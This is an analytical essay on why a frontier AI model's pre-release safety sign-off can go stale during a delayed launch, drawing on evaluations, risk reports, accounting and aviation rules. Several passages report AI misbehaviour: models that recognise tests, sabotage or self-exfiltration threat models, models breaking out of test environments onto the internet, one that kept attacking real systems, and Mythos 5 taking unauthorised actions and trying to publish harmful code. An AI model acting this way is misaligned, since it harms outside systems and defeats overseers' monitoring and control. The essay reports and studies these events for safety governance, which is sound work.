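# Re-evaluating an AI model's safety when its release is delayed and its deployment environment changes

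## What a release sign-off rests on

Before an AI developer releases a new model, its staff, and often outside specialists, test whether the model could help people do serious harm or could do such harm on its own. A responsible person or body at the company then signs off on the release by deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the launch is delayed, a sign-off from March may be used for a release in September. Even if the model hasn't changed, that judgement may be out of date, because it also depended on who would use the model, with which tools, and against what defences.

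Evaluating a model's safety before release is a new and mostly voluntary practice. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) cites only a few early projects, including an outside group's test of whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread copies of themselves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law yet requires developers to use outside evaluators, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it.

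### Threat models, tests and the decision

An assessment starts from threat models, which are specific accounts of how a model could lead to harm. Testers use them to decide what to look for. In one from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, someone with an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon. In another, a major AI company relies on an AI system that sabotages the company's work, perhaps including the evidence about the system's own safety.

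Some tests measure capability, meaning whether the model could cause extreme harm if someone misused it or if it had bad aims of its own. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models on biology, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 322 practical virology questions. The model scored 52 percent, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test. Other tests concern behaviour, or what Shevlane and colleagues call the propensity to cause harm. These are harder to build because a model saying it doesn't mind being switched off is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

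A capability score also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. This can involve better prompts, tools, supporting software or extra computation. For its hands-on biology tasks, SecureBio let GPT-5.5 write and run code and use specialist software. Without such help, a model may fail at something it can do, so a low score from a test with little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

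Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who gets access, and monitoring use. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, internal teams typically assess the model's capabilities first and then its safeguards.

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk assessment, colleagues look for flaws in it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the assessment and the deployment plans based on it. They have to judge how much risk remains after mitigations and whether the benefits justify it. Developers sometimes write up such reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

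### From the day of the test to the day of release

None of these tests measures risk itself. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that an evaluation may examine a bare model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or how much better people perform with AI help, but that it never measures biological risk directly. Risk also depends on the deployment environment, meaning everything outside the model that affects harm: users, attackers, defences, connected tools, and the other models people can get. The person who signs off therefore has to infer from test results on one day that the risk will be acceptable on a later day, among people who have not yet used the model. That inference depends on four assumptions.

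The released model has to be the one that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing fixes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. A government institute that tests the model and a member of the public who opens it a month later therefore use the same model. The essay concludes that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update, but this is true of little beyond the weights. Shevlane and colleagues put "factors beyond the AI system" first in their list of limitations. A model might come to use other, newer models as tools, or society might turn out less resilient than people had assumed, and either could happen without an update to the model.

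The safeguards on release day also have to be at least as strong as the ones the sign-off relied on. Filters and access rules are separate from the model's weights, so a developer can loosen or tighten them without changing the model. They can also differ deliberately between testing and release. OpenAI's biological content filters were off while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how accurately the model would refuse harmful requests in public use.

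The sign-off also depends on the deployment environment staying the same in every way that affects the risk of harm. The environment changes every day, but most changes don't affect that risk. A new trick for getting past refusals does, and a new tool that lets the model operate other computers might.

The fourth assumption is that the tests are still considered good. Researchers can learn something about testing that makes an old result less reliable, even if neither the model nor the world has changed. Shevlane and colleagues recount that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Tests without that technique could have understated what it could do. A newer worry is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need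 for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes its growing effect on tests for deception, especially black-box tests, in which evaluators see only inputs and outputs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, is less pessimistic about what testing can still show. He told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of any very long-term goal. Even so, if researchers found in June that a model had recognised its March tests as tests, the March results would be weaker evidence than they were at sign-off.

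### Five dates and one delayed model

The "date of an assessment" can mean any of at least five dates, as a made-up case shows. A developer tests a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April, but postpones and releases it unchanged on 1 September. The 10 and 20 March dates in the table are also illustrative, as is the assumption that the company publishes its risk report on the day of release.

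| Date | Meaning | As planned | After the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation date | The day on which the tests behind the sign-off ran | 1 March | 1 March |
| Coverage date | The day as of which the risk report claims its facts are complete | 10 March | 10 March |
| Decision date | The day of the sign-off | 20 March | 20 March |
| Publication date | The day on which the report becomes public | 1 April | 1 September |
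| Release date | The day on which the intended users get the model | 1 April | 1 September |

The delay moves publication and release and leaves the other dates where they were. On the original plan the test results would have been 31 days old at release. They are now 184 days old. ("Coverage date" is Anthropic's term, and the company allows at most 30 days between that date and publication.)

Real timelines are less tidy, partly because testing takes more than a day. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually full timeline for an OpenAI model. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December. Dating the evidence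 by the summary would make the earliest tests seem more than a month newer than they were.

A safety report can come out months after the period it covers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined AI agents in use inside four developers between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The report was published on 19 May, two months after that period ended. METR states the dates of the period at the top of the summary, which helps later readers more than the publication date alone.

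### How long outside testers get

Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026). Researchers often share a single access point with a usage cap, so they hit the limit before they can run anything large.

Evaluators' own accounts confirm that testing windows are short. In its disclosure on GPT-6 Astra, which NPR reported in September, SecureBio wrote that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.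 SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight calendar days in April. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, which was much better but still short of 20.

It is less clear whether testing windows are shrinking in general. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the access times that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and the blogger only spot-checked it, so the figures need further checking. According to the post, METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, while the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If these figures are right, very short windows have existed for at least two years. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the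 experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the problem arises because access is voluntary, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. When a release is delayed, the sign-off may rest on outside tests that the testers themselves considered rushed, even though a five-month delay leaves time for several 20-business-day testing periods if the developer keeps their access open.

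### The version that testers saw

Outside testers work on a snapshot, a saved version of a model that may differ, sometimes deliberately, from the version that ships. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to the planned deployment, with the tools and safeguards that users will have. It also asks for snapshots with the safety filters and safety training removed, which show what capabilities an attacker would have if the safeguards failed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes both kinds, calling them a "representative launch candidate" and a "railfree" variant.

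The snapshot also changes when developers fix problems that testing finds. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the external biological filters off, rarely refused tasks about evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio told OpenAI, it received an updated variant that refused every such task. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The first result therefore described a configuration that OpenAI had since replaced, and the sign-off had to rest on the later result. If SecureBio's access had ended with its preliminary findings on 30 October, nobody outside OpenAI might have checked the fix.

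In the running example, the model released on 1 September is exactly the model tested on 1 March, so this difficulty does not arise. We need to explain only the effect of the six months between test and release, and of whatever happened during them.

### Risk while the model waits

A powerful model can endanger the public even while its release is postponed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes three ways this can happen while the model is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights. Employees may misuse the model without anyone outside knowing it exists. Or AI agents working in the company may pursue aims that nobody gave them, for instance by sabotaging research or copying themselves out. Testing before sale suits products whose main danger is to the buyer, such as cars and toys. METR compares powerful models more closely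 to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security starts long before deployment.

The risks also differ in how easily a developer can stop them. A developer can withdraw a model from the public, or tell its own staff to stop using it, and the misuse risk from that use ends, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist and security is weak.

METR calls testing before release probably necessary but insufficient, and wants companies to test earlier, at least before widespread internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further in a post that Axios quoted: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". His claim had support from an incident that same month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. The claim seems right for misaligned agents but too strong for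 misuse by outsiders, most of whom can't use a model until it is released or stolen.

Practice has started to move the same way. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. In November 2026, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first work concerns models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. For misalignment risks, METR (2026) now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than an assessment of one model when it is publicly deployed.

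In the running example, the 20 March sign-off addressed public release. The delay from 1 April to 1 September removed the risk of misuse by ordinary customers for those five months, because the public had no access to the model. The weights stayed on the company's servers the whole time. If staff were using the model during the delay, it was writing code and running tasks inside the company under an approval that may never have covered internal use.

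## Fixing the facts at a date

While experts write a risk assessment, the company they are describing keeps changing. Engineers update filters, staff start using new models, and outsiders find new attacks. If the experts added each change as it happened, every reviewer would read a slightly different document, and an objection to one draft might not apply to the next. The experts can avoid this by choosing a date and describing everything as it stood then.

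Anthropic used a cutoff date in its pilot risk report before its policy required one. The report (Anthropic, 2025) relied largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, the day the company completed the main draft for review by an internal stress-testing team and METR. Anthropic later edited the text in response to their comments, but only to clarify the situation as of that date, and it didn't add new safeguards. If it had fixed each weakness the reviewers found and written the fix into the report, readers couldn't have told whether the original safeguards were good enough.

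People who read an assessment months later also need to know what date its facts apply to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but they write that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and their review came out on 20 October, 97 days after the date the report's facts applied to. Their judgement is therefore about Anthropic in mid-July, and anyone relying on it in October has to find out separately what happened in between.

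Dates also help readers tell a correction from a change of mind. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a public account of the models' test results, originally described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. On 25 June, Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" and recorded the correction in a dated changelog. In August, it rated the risk from misalignment "low". Without the changelog, the company would seem to have become less worried in June and more worried again in August, but the June edit only fixed a mistake.

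### The coverage date

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, a company-wide assessment, every three to six months. Until July 2026, each report had to cover all models that were publicly deployed at the time of publication, including any launched in the last week of drafting. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July, replaced this requirement with the coverage date and its 30-day limit. Anthropic now commits to giving a complete account of its models and activities only as of the coverage date.

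The company has to describe the security, deployment and alignment mitigations it had in place on the coverage date and discuss how well they work. It may add more recent information but doesn't guarantee that this information is complete. If a report with a coverage date of 15 July mentions no changes to a filter, there should have been no important change in early July, but there may have been an unreported one later in the month.

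Anthropic explains the rule in the policy's changelog. It wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, and it expected that to be easier if the writers didn't have to add very recent changes at short notice. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic keeps the older idea and still promises details of its models' safety "at the time of publication", which is more than the detailed rule guarantees.

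Under the policy, a model used only inside the company belongs in the report if staff were using it by the coverage date and if, by publication, Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Suppose staff started using a model on 10 July, and Anthropic determined only on 5 August, before publishing the report, that it could pose such risks. The model would still belong in a report with a coverage date of 15 July.

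Readers may also rely on the description for some time after the coverage date. Anthropic commits to keeping its practices in line with the description, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report. Reports can be six months apart and 30 days old when published, so the latest complete description may be about seven months old just before the next one appears.

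In the running example, the developer's report has a coverage date of 10 March, and the delay moves publication to 1 September, 175 days later. Anthropic's rule would require a coverage date of 2 August or later, so the developer would have to describe its filters, access limits and security again. It wouldn't have to repeat any tests. Earlier versions of the policy set intervals for testing, but version 3.4 requires only that the report include evaluation results and sets no maximum age for them. A report with a coverage date in August could still rely on capability scores from 1 March.

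### Analyses between reports

Risk Reports don't follow the release calendar, so the policy also requires off-cycle analyses of individual models. It requires one when Anthropic publicly deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

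Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, analyses a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rates its risk as very low but higher than that of the company's previous models. A critical post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that such a discussion was already overdue. Anthropic had given its launch partners access weeks before the public announcement, and the post finds no principled definition of "public release" that includes the later release to about 40 more organisations but excludes the earlier one to the partners. The criticism points to a real weakness in the rule, because a developer can delay a duty that begins with "public" deployment by releasing a model in stages. Anthropic refined its approach to off-cycle analyses in May, but version 3.4 still doesn't define public deployment.

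The two rules also don't fully cover delayed releases. Both depend on how a new model compares with earlier ones, so neither applies merely because attackers have improved or a filter has failed. Chemical and biological risks count only once a model is publicly deployed, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish an analysis of those risks while a model is unreleased. A long wait can even make an analysis less likely. If the developer in the running example had published an analysis of an equally capable model in June, the delayed model would no longer be significantly more capable than every model analysed so far, and its release in September wouldn't require a new analysis.

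In each Risk Report, Anthropic also has to discuss noteworthy changes in its mitigations since the previous report and review decisions it made between reports to deploy in-scope models internally. It explains how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what has been learned since. Judging them in hindsight is fair only if there is a record of what the company knew when it decided.

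### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, 30 days after the report's coverage date of 15 July, the longest gap its policy allows. During those 30 days, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest break-in happens and nobody notices |
| 15 July | Coverage date of the Risk Report |
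| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a similar failure of its own |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its evaluation transcripts |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports a separate incident |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report |

Three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, were taking "capture the flag" cybersecurity tests, in which the task is to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were run without cyber safeguards on purpose. Anthropic recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that an error in a third party's setup of the test environment let them reach the internet. In its first account, Anthropic wrote that the models had exploited no complex vulnerabilities and had kept to their assigned task. An older model sometimes kept attacking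 after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest model stopped once it recognised this.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress drew attention to how long the incidents took to find. By Anthropic's account, the earliest went undetected for about three months, and the company began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

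The fourth incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own cybersecurity tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating comes from a long argument, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into harm from known misalignment, harm from unknown severe misalignment that would show up across many situations, and harm from unknown severe misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. For each part, the calculation has the same form:

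risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a risk rating of "very low" but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. He agrees with the choice and points out that Anthropic rates one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the total could hardly be lower.

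Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also takes the report as a sign that Anthropic finds it hard to understand the capabilities and risks of its own models. The break-ins could be one reason for the uncertainty. An undetected break-in most directly affects the last factor in the formula, because monitoring can't prevent harm that nobody sees. Anthropic relies partly on automated checks of its logs to catch dangerous behaviour. thezvi objects, pointing to 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended access to the open internet during an evaluation, which the company noticed only in a later review. The objection has some force, but less than the number suggests, because much of Anthropic's argument concerns models that its own staff use. A failure to read transcripts from a third party's test environment is only indirect evidence of how well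 the company monitors those models.

Other things changed between the February and August reports too. The August report covers Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic has no current plans to release. Axios quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of this model than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements. We can't tell whether the break-ins contributed to the new rating or whether more capable models and weaker tests fully explain it. If the break-ins did contribute, a report that covers facts only up to 15 July includes a rating based partly on what Anthropic learned after 23 July. The policy allows this. The rating would then be more useful on the day of publication, but harder to use as a record of how risky things looked in mid-July.

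Anthropic has also downgraded a verdict it gave in its February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, it had run these chats without the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons. The filters were therefore off when it published the February report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the August report, calls the change a quiet retroactive downgrade. Because the February report was dated, readers can see that the verdict was wrong when Anthropic gave it, rather than becoming wrong later.

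### Whether a month is too long

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that a coverage date one month before publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while". Events during that month support him. Besides the four incidents, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the coverage date, so the report didn't have to cover it. Meanwhile, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, its next model, because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anyone who read the report on 14 August and took it as current would have been wrong about which models Anthropic offered and what its competitors were doing.

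There is still a good case for the fixed date, because the report is 186 pages long and its conclusions depend on one another. If Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, were false, many of the later claims would fail too. A late addition can therefore force both authors and reviewers to recheck reasoning far from the changed paragraph.

New facts are also often unreliable at first. In a later assessment of the July disclosures, Anthropic was most concerned about the incident with Mythos 5. The model had worked persistently to publish harmful code on PyPI, the site where programmers get most of their ready-made Python software, and had repeatedly said it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that it was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more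 likely. This makes the incident look worse than it did in the first account. Authors who had rushed to include that account might have had to revise their conclusions again within weeks.

A shorter limit would also have helped only partly. With a 14-day limit, the coverage date would have been 31 July, and the report would have covered the three disclosed incidents. But the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed since April, so a report with a coverage date in May or June would still have missed it. Slow detection delayed the reporting of that incident by about three months, and the reporting rule delayed it by at most one. The better remedy for a month-old report is probably to add a short, dated supplement on what has happened since and leave the main assessment unchanged.

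### How accountants treat later news

Accountants have a more precise rule for this problem. A company's annual accounts describe its position at the end of a period, often 31 December, but the directors approve them weeks or months later. IAS 10, the international accounting standard on events after the reporting period, sets out how companies should treat information that arrives in between.

If the news is evidence of a condition that already existed on 31 December, the company has to change its figures. Accountants call this an adjusting event. For example, a customer that goes bankrupt in January was usually already in trouble in December, so the money it owed was worth less than the draft accounts showed. If the condition arose only afterwards, as when a factory burns down in January, the event is non-adjusting and the figures stay as they are. If the fire is important enough to influence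 readers, the company describes it in a note and estimates its financial effect if it can.

This obligation lasts until someone authorises the accounts for issue, and the company must state the date and who authorised them. If important errors are found after that, a separate standard, IAS 8, requires the company to restate the earlier figures. Anthropic's revision of its February verdict resembles such a restatement.

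Anthropic's policy is vaguer. It lets the company include information "more recent than the coverage date", which could mean information about later events or newly learned facts about earlier ones. The April break-in happened three months before the coverage date, but Anthropic learned of it after that date, so whether the report had to include it depends on the reading. A rule like IAS 10 would remove the ambiguity by requiring the report to include any evidence about conditions on or before 15 July that arrives before publication, and to put important later developments in a separate note. Anthropic already follows this principle for internal models, counting what it learns about their risks up to publication.

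### How aircraft regulators freeze the standards

US rules for certifying aircraft instead fix the standards that the product has to meet. Designing an airliner takes years, and a manufacturer couldn't finish if every new safety requirement applied to aircraft still in development. Under the federal regulation 14 CFR 21.17, the applicant for a type certificate, which approves a design, generally has to meet the requirements in force on the day it applied. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can add special conditions for novel features.

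This protection expires when the application does, after five years for transport aircraft such as airliners and three years for other types, unless the FAA accepts at the start that the project needs longer. A manufacturer that runs out of time can apply again under the current rules or ask for an extension. With an extension, it picks a new date for the applicable requirements, which can't be earlier than five years (or three) before the certificate is issued. For example, if a manufacturer applies for an airliner certificate on 1 January 2020, gets an extension, and receives the certificate on 1 July 2026, the aircraft has to meet the requirements of 1 July 2021 or later. The manufacturer may also choose to follow a newer requirement, but then it has to follow any others that the FAA finds directly related.

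AI developers change their standards much faster. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 and its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July. If Anthropic had tested a model on 1 March and released it on 1 September, two of the thresholds used to approve it would have changed in between, and the policy has no rule for which version applies. The model could pass under one version and fail under the other without any change in its abilities.

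Freezing the thresholds at the start of testing would prevent a developer from loosening them after seeing the results. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He wants a much higher bar for changing rules in response to a pending event. But a freeze would also let a company exempt a delayed model from a stricter threshold it had since adopted for good reasons. A sensible version for AI would keep the old threshold as a minimum and apply any stricter one as well, with a time limit far shorter than five years.

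### Three events after 15 July

The accounting distinction helps classify what happened after the August report's coverage date. The easiest case is the earliest of the break-ins disclosed on 30 July. It happened in April, so the faulty test environment and the failure to notice it were already facts on 15 July. In accounting terms, its disclosure is an adjusting event, and Anthropic was right to let it influence the rating, if it did.

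The incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August is harder to classify. Even if the model acted after 15 July, Mythos 5 was already in use by then and probably already had a tendency to take unauthorised actions. The incident resembles the customer's bankruptcy in January, a new event that shows something was already wrong.

In accounting terms, the release of Claude Opus 5 is a non-adjusting event. The public couldn't use the model on 15 July, so a description of the models available that day is correct without it. An accountant would leave the assessment unchanged and mention the release in a note.

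Such a note may be enough for accounts, which mostly describe a period that is over, but a release decision is about harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose that in the running example a large DNA supplier stops screening its orders in June. The report with a coverage date of 10 March is still correct, because the supplier was screening then. But on 1 September people who want to misuse the model will find it easier to get dangerous DNA than the sign-off assumed, and the remaining risk may no longer be acceptable.

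Both of the older rules make exceptions for cases like this. Under IAS 10, if the directors decide after the period ends on 31 December to close the business, or find they have no realistic alternative, the company may no longer prepare its accounts as if it would continue trading. An aircraft that meets every frozen requirement still can't get its certificate if the FAA finds a feature that makes it unsafe.

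The distinction determines how widely a developer should look for other mistakes. If testers discover in June that their March test environment was faulty, every result from that environment is doubtful, including those used to release models already on sale. If a supplier stops screening in June, the March results are as reliable as before, but the developer has to reconsider every release that relied on the screening, including the postponed one.

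## What can change while the model stays the same

In the running example, the model sits untouched on the company's servers from the tests on 1 March until its release on 1 September. The risk of releasing it can still change, because it depends on more than the model:

risk = R(model, safeguards, deployment environment)

An environmental change happens after the evaluation date and alters the risk without any change to the model's weights or the developer's safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives two examples: better supporting software and new ways of attacking. Either can make stronger safeguards necessary even if the model is no more capable than before.

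Five kinds of change matter here: better software and more computation around the model, new tools and permissions, new knowledge among attackers, changes in defences, and better test methods. Better test methods fit the definition only loosely, because they change what the developer knows about the risk and not the risk itself. They belong on the list because the sign-off rests on that knowledge. (Rival companies' releases also change the environment, mainly by changing how much risk this model adds.)

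### Changes to the model or its safeguards

A product's name is a poor guide to whether the model has changed. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported testing a newer snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. The snapshot completed both ranges, including one that no model had completed before. This was a change to the model because the snapshot had different weights under the same name.

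When a model recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, it looks the information up and its weights stay the same, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Giving a model access to new documents therefore changes its environment. This is easier to undo than a change to the weights, because a company can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

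When a developer loosens a filter, it changes a safeguard, but when an outsider finds a trick that gets past the filter, the environment has changed, even though the filter stops less in both cases. A product launch can change both the safeguards and the environment. For example, a developer might connect its model to email, which changes the environment, and also drop the rule that a person must approve each message, which weakens a safeguard. A developer that records only one of these changes will misjudge their combined effect.

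### Better software and more computation

A model runs inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it the task, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. Testers also set a budget for how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the model can read and write, and stop it when it reaches that budget. If someone later writes a better harness or pays for a bigger budget, the model can achieve more with the same weights.

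In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the "compute-equivalent gain" of various techniques for improving a model. A technique has a gain of 5 if a model using it performs as well as one trained with five times the compute performs without it. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and required no training. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some of the techniques also involve a little extra training, which would count here as a change to the model.

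ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness on the same day. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and it scores how efficiently a model plays compared with people. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations into summaries (called compaction).

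The two headline scores came from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is 36 points at maximum effort in both harnesses. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. With effort set to "none", Astra did better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, at about $17,000 against $26,000 for the runs at maximum effort.

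OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained most of the mechanism in July. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with its findings.

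*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a score reported without an account of the elicitation describes only a test configuration, which matters when the score is used for a sign-off. If a developer tested Astra only in the Standard harness and its customers used the other, more effective one, the test would understate what customers could do with the model.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about danger. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A gain of 36 points on puzzles doesn't imply a similar gain in breaking into a bank or growing a virus. The Provider Adapter would add little to a safety test that already preserved the model's reasoning. Astra also didn't improve over time, since both results come from the same day. Many people overlooked the effect of the harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's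 AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness.

Hacking tests give evidence closer to the risks that reviewers must weigh before signing off on a release. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. For the best current models on narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, about 8 percent of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and a run with the larger budget cost only about $10 on average. For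 longer simulated attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that using ten times as many tokens produced gains of up to 59 percent and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

Cheaper computation can raise the risk from an unchanged model. AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. As an illustration, it suggests that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds roughly 5 points. If the price of tokens halved during a six-month delay, an attacker with the same amount of money could buy twice as many tokens and raise the success rate by roughly 5 points.

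The gains vary a lot between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual. Scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, though the test used only twelve problems and the gain differed widely between models. Scores rose by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming, and HealthBench, which tests medical answers. The usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro was already up to 16 million tokens, so there was little left to gain, but this doesn't explain the HealthBench result, because its usual budget was small.

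AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in programming and hacking. If that is right, then as computation gets cheaper, a March score for hacking will go out of date faster than one for medical or laboratory advice. The evidence on laboratory advice is indirect, though, because none of these benchmarks measures how much a model can help with biological weapons.

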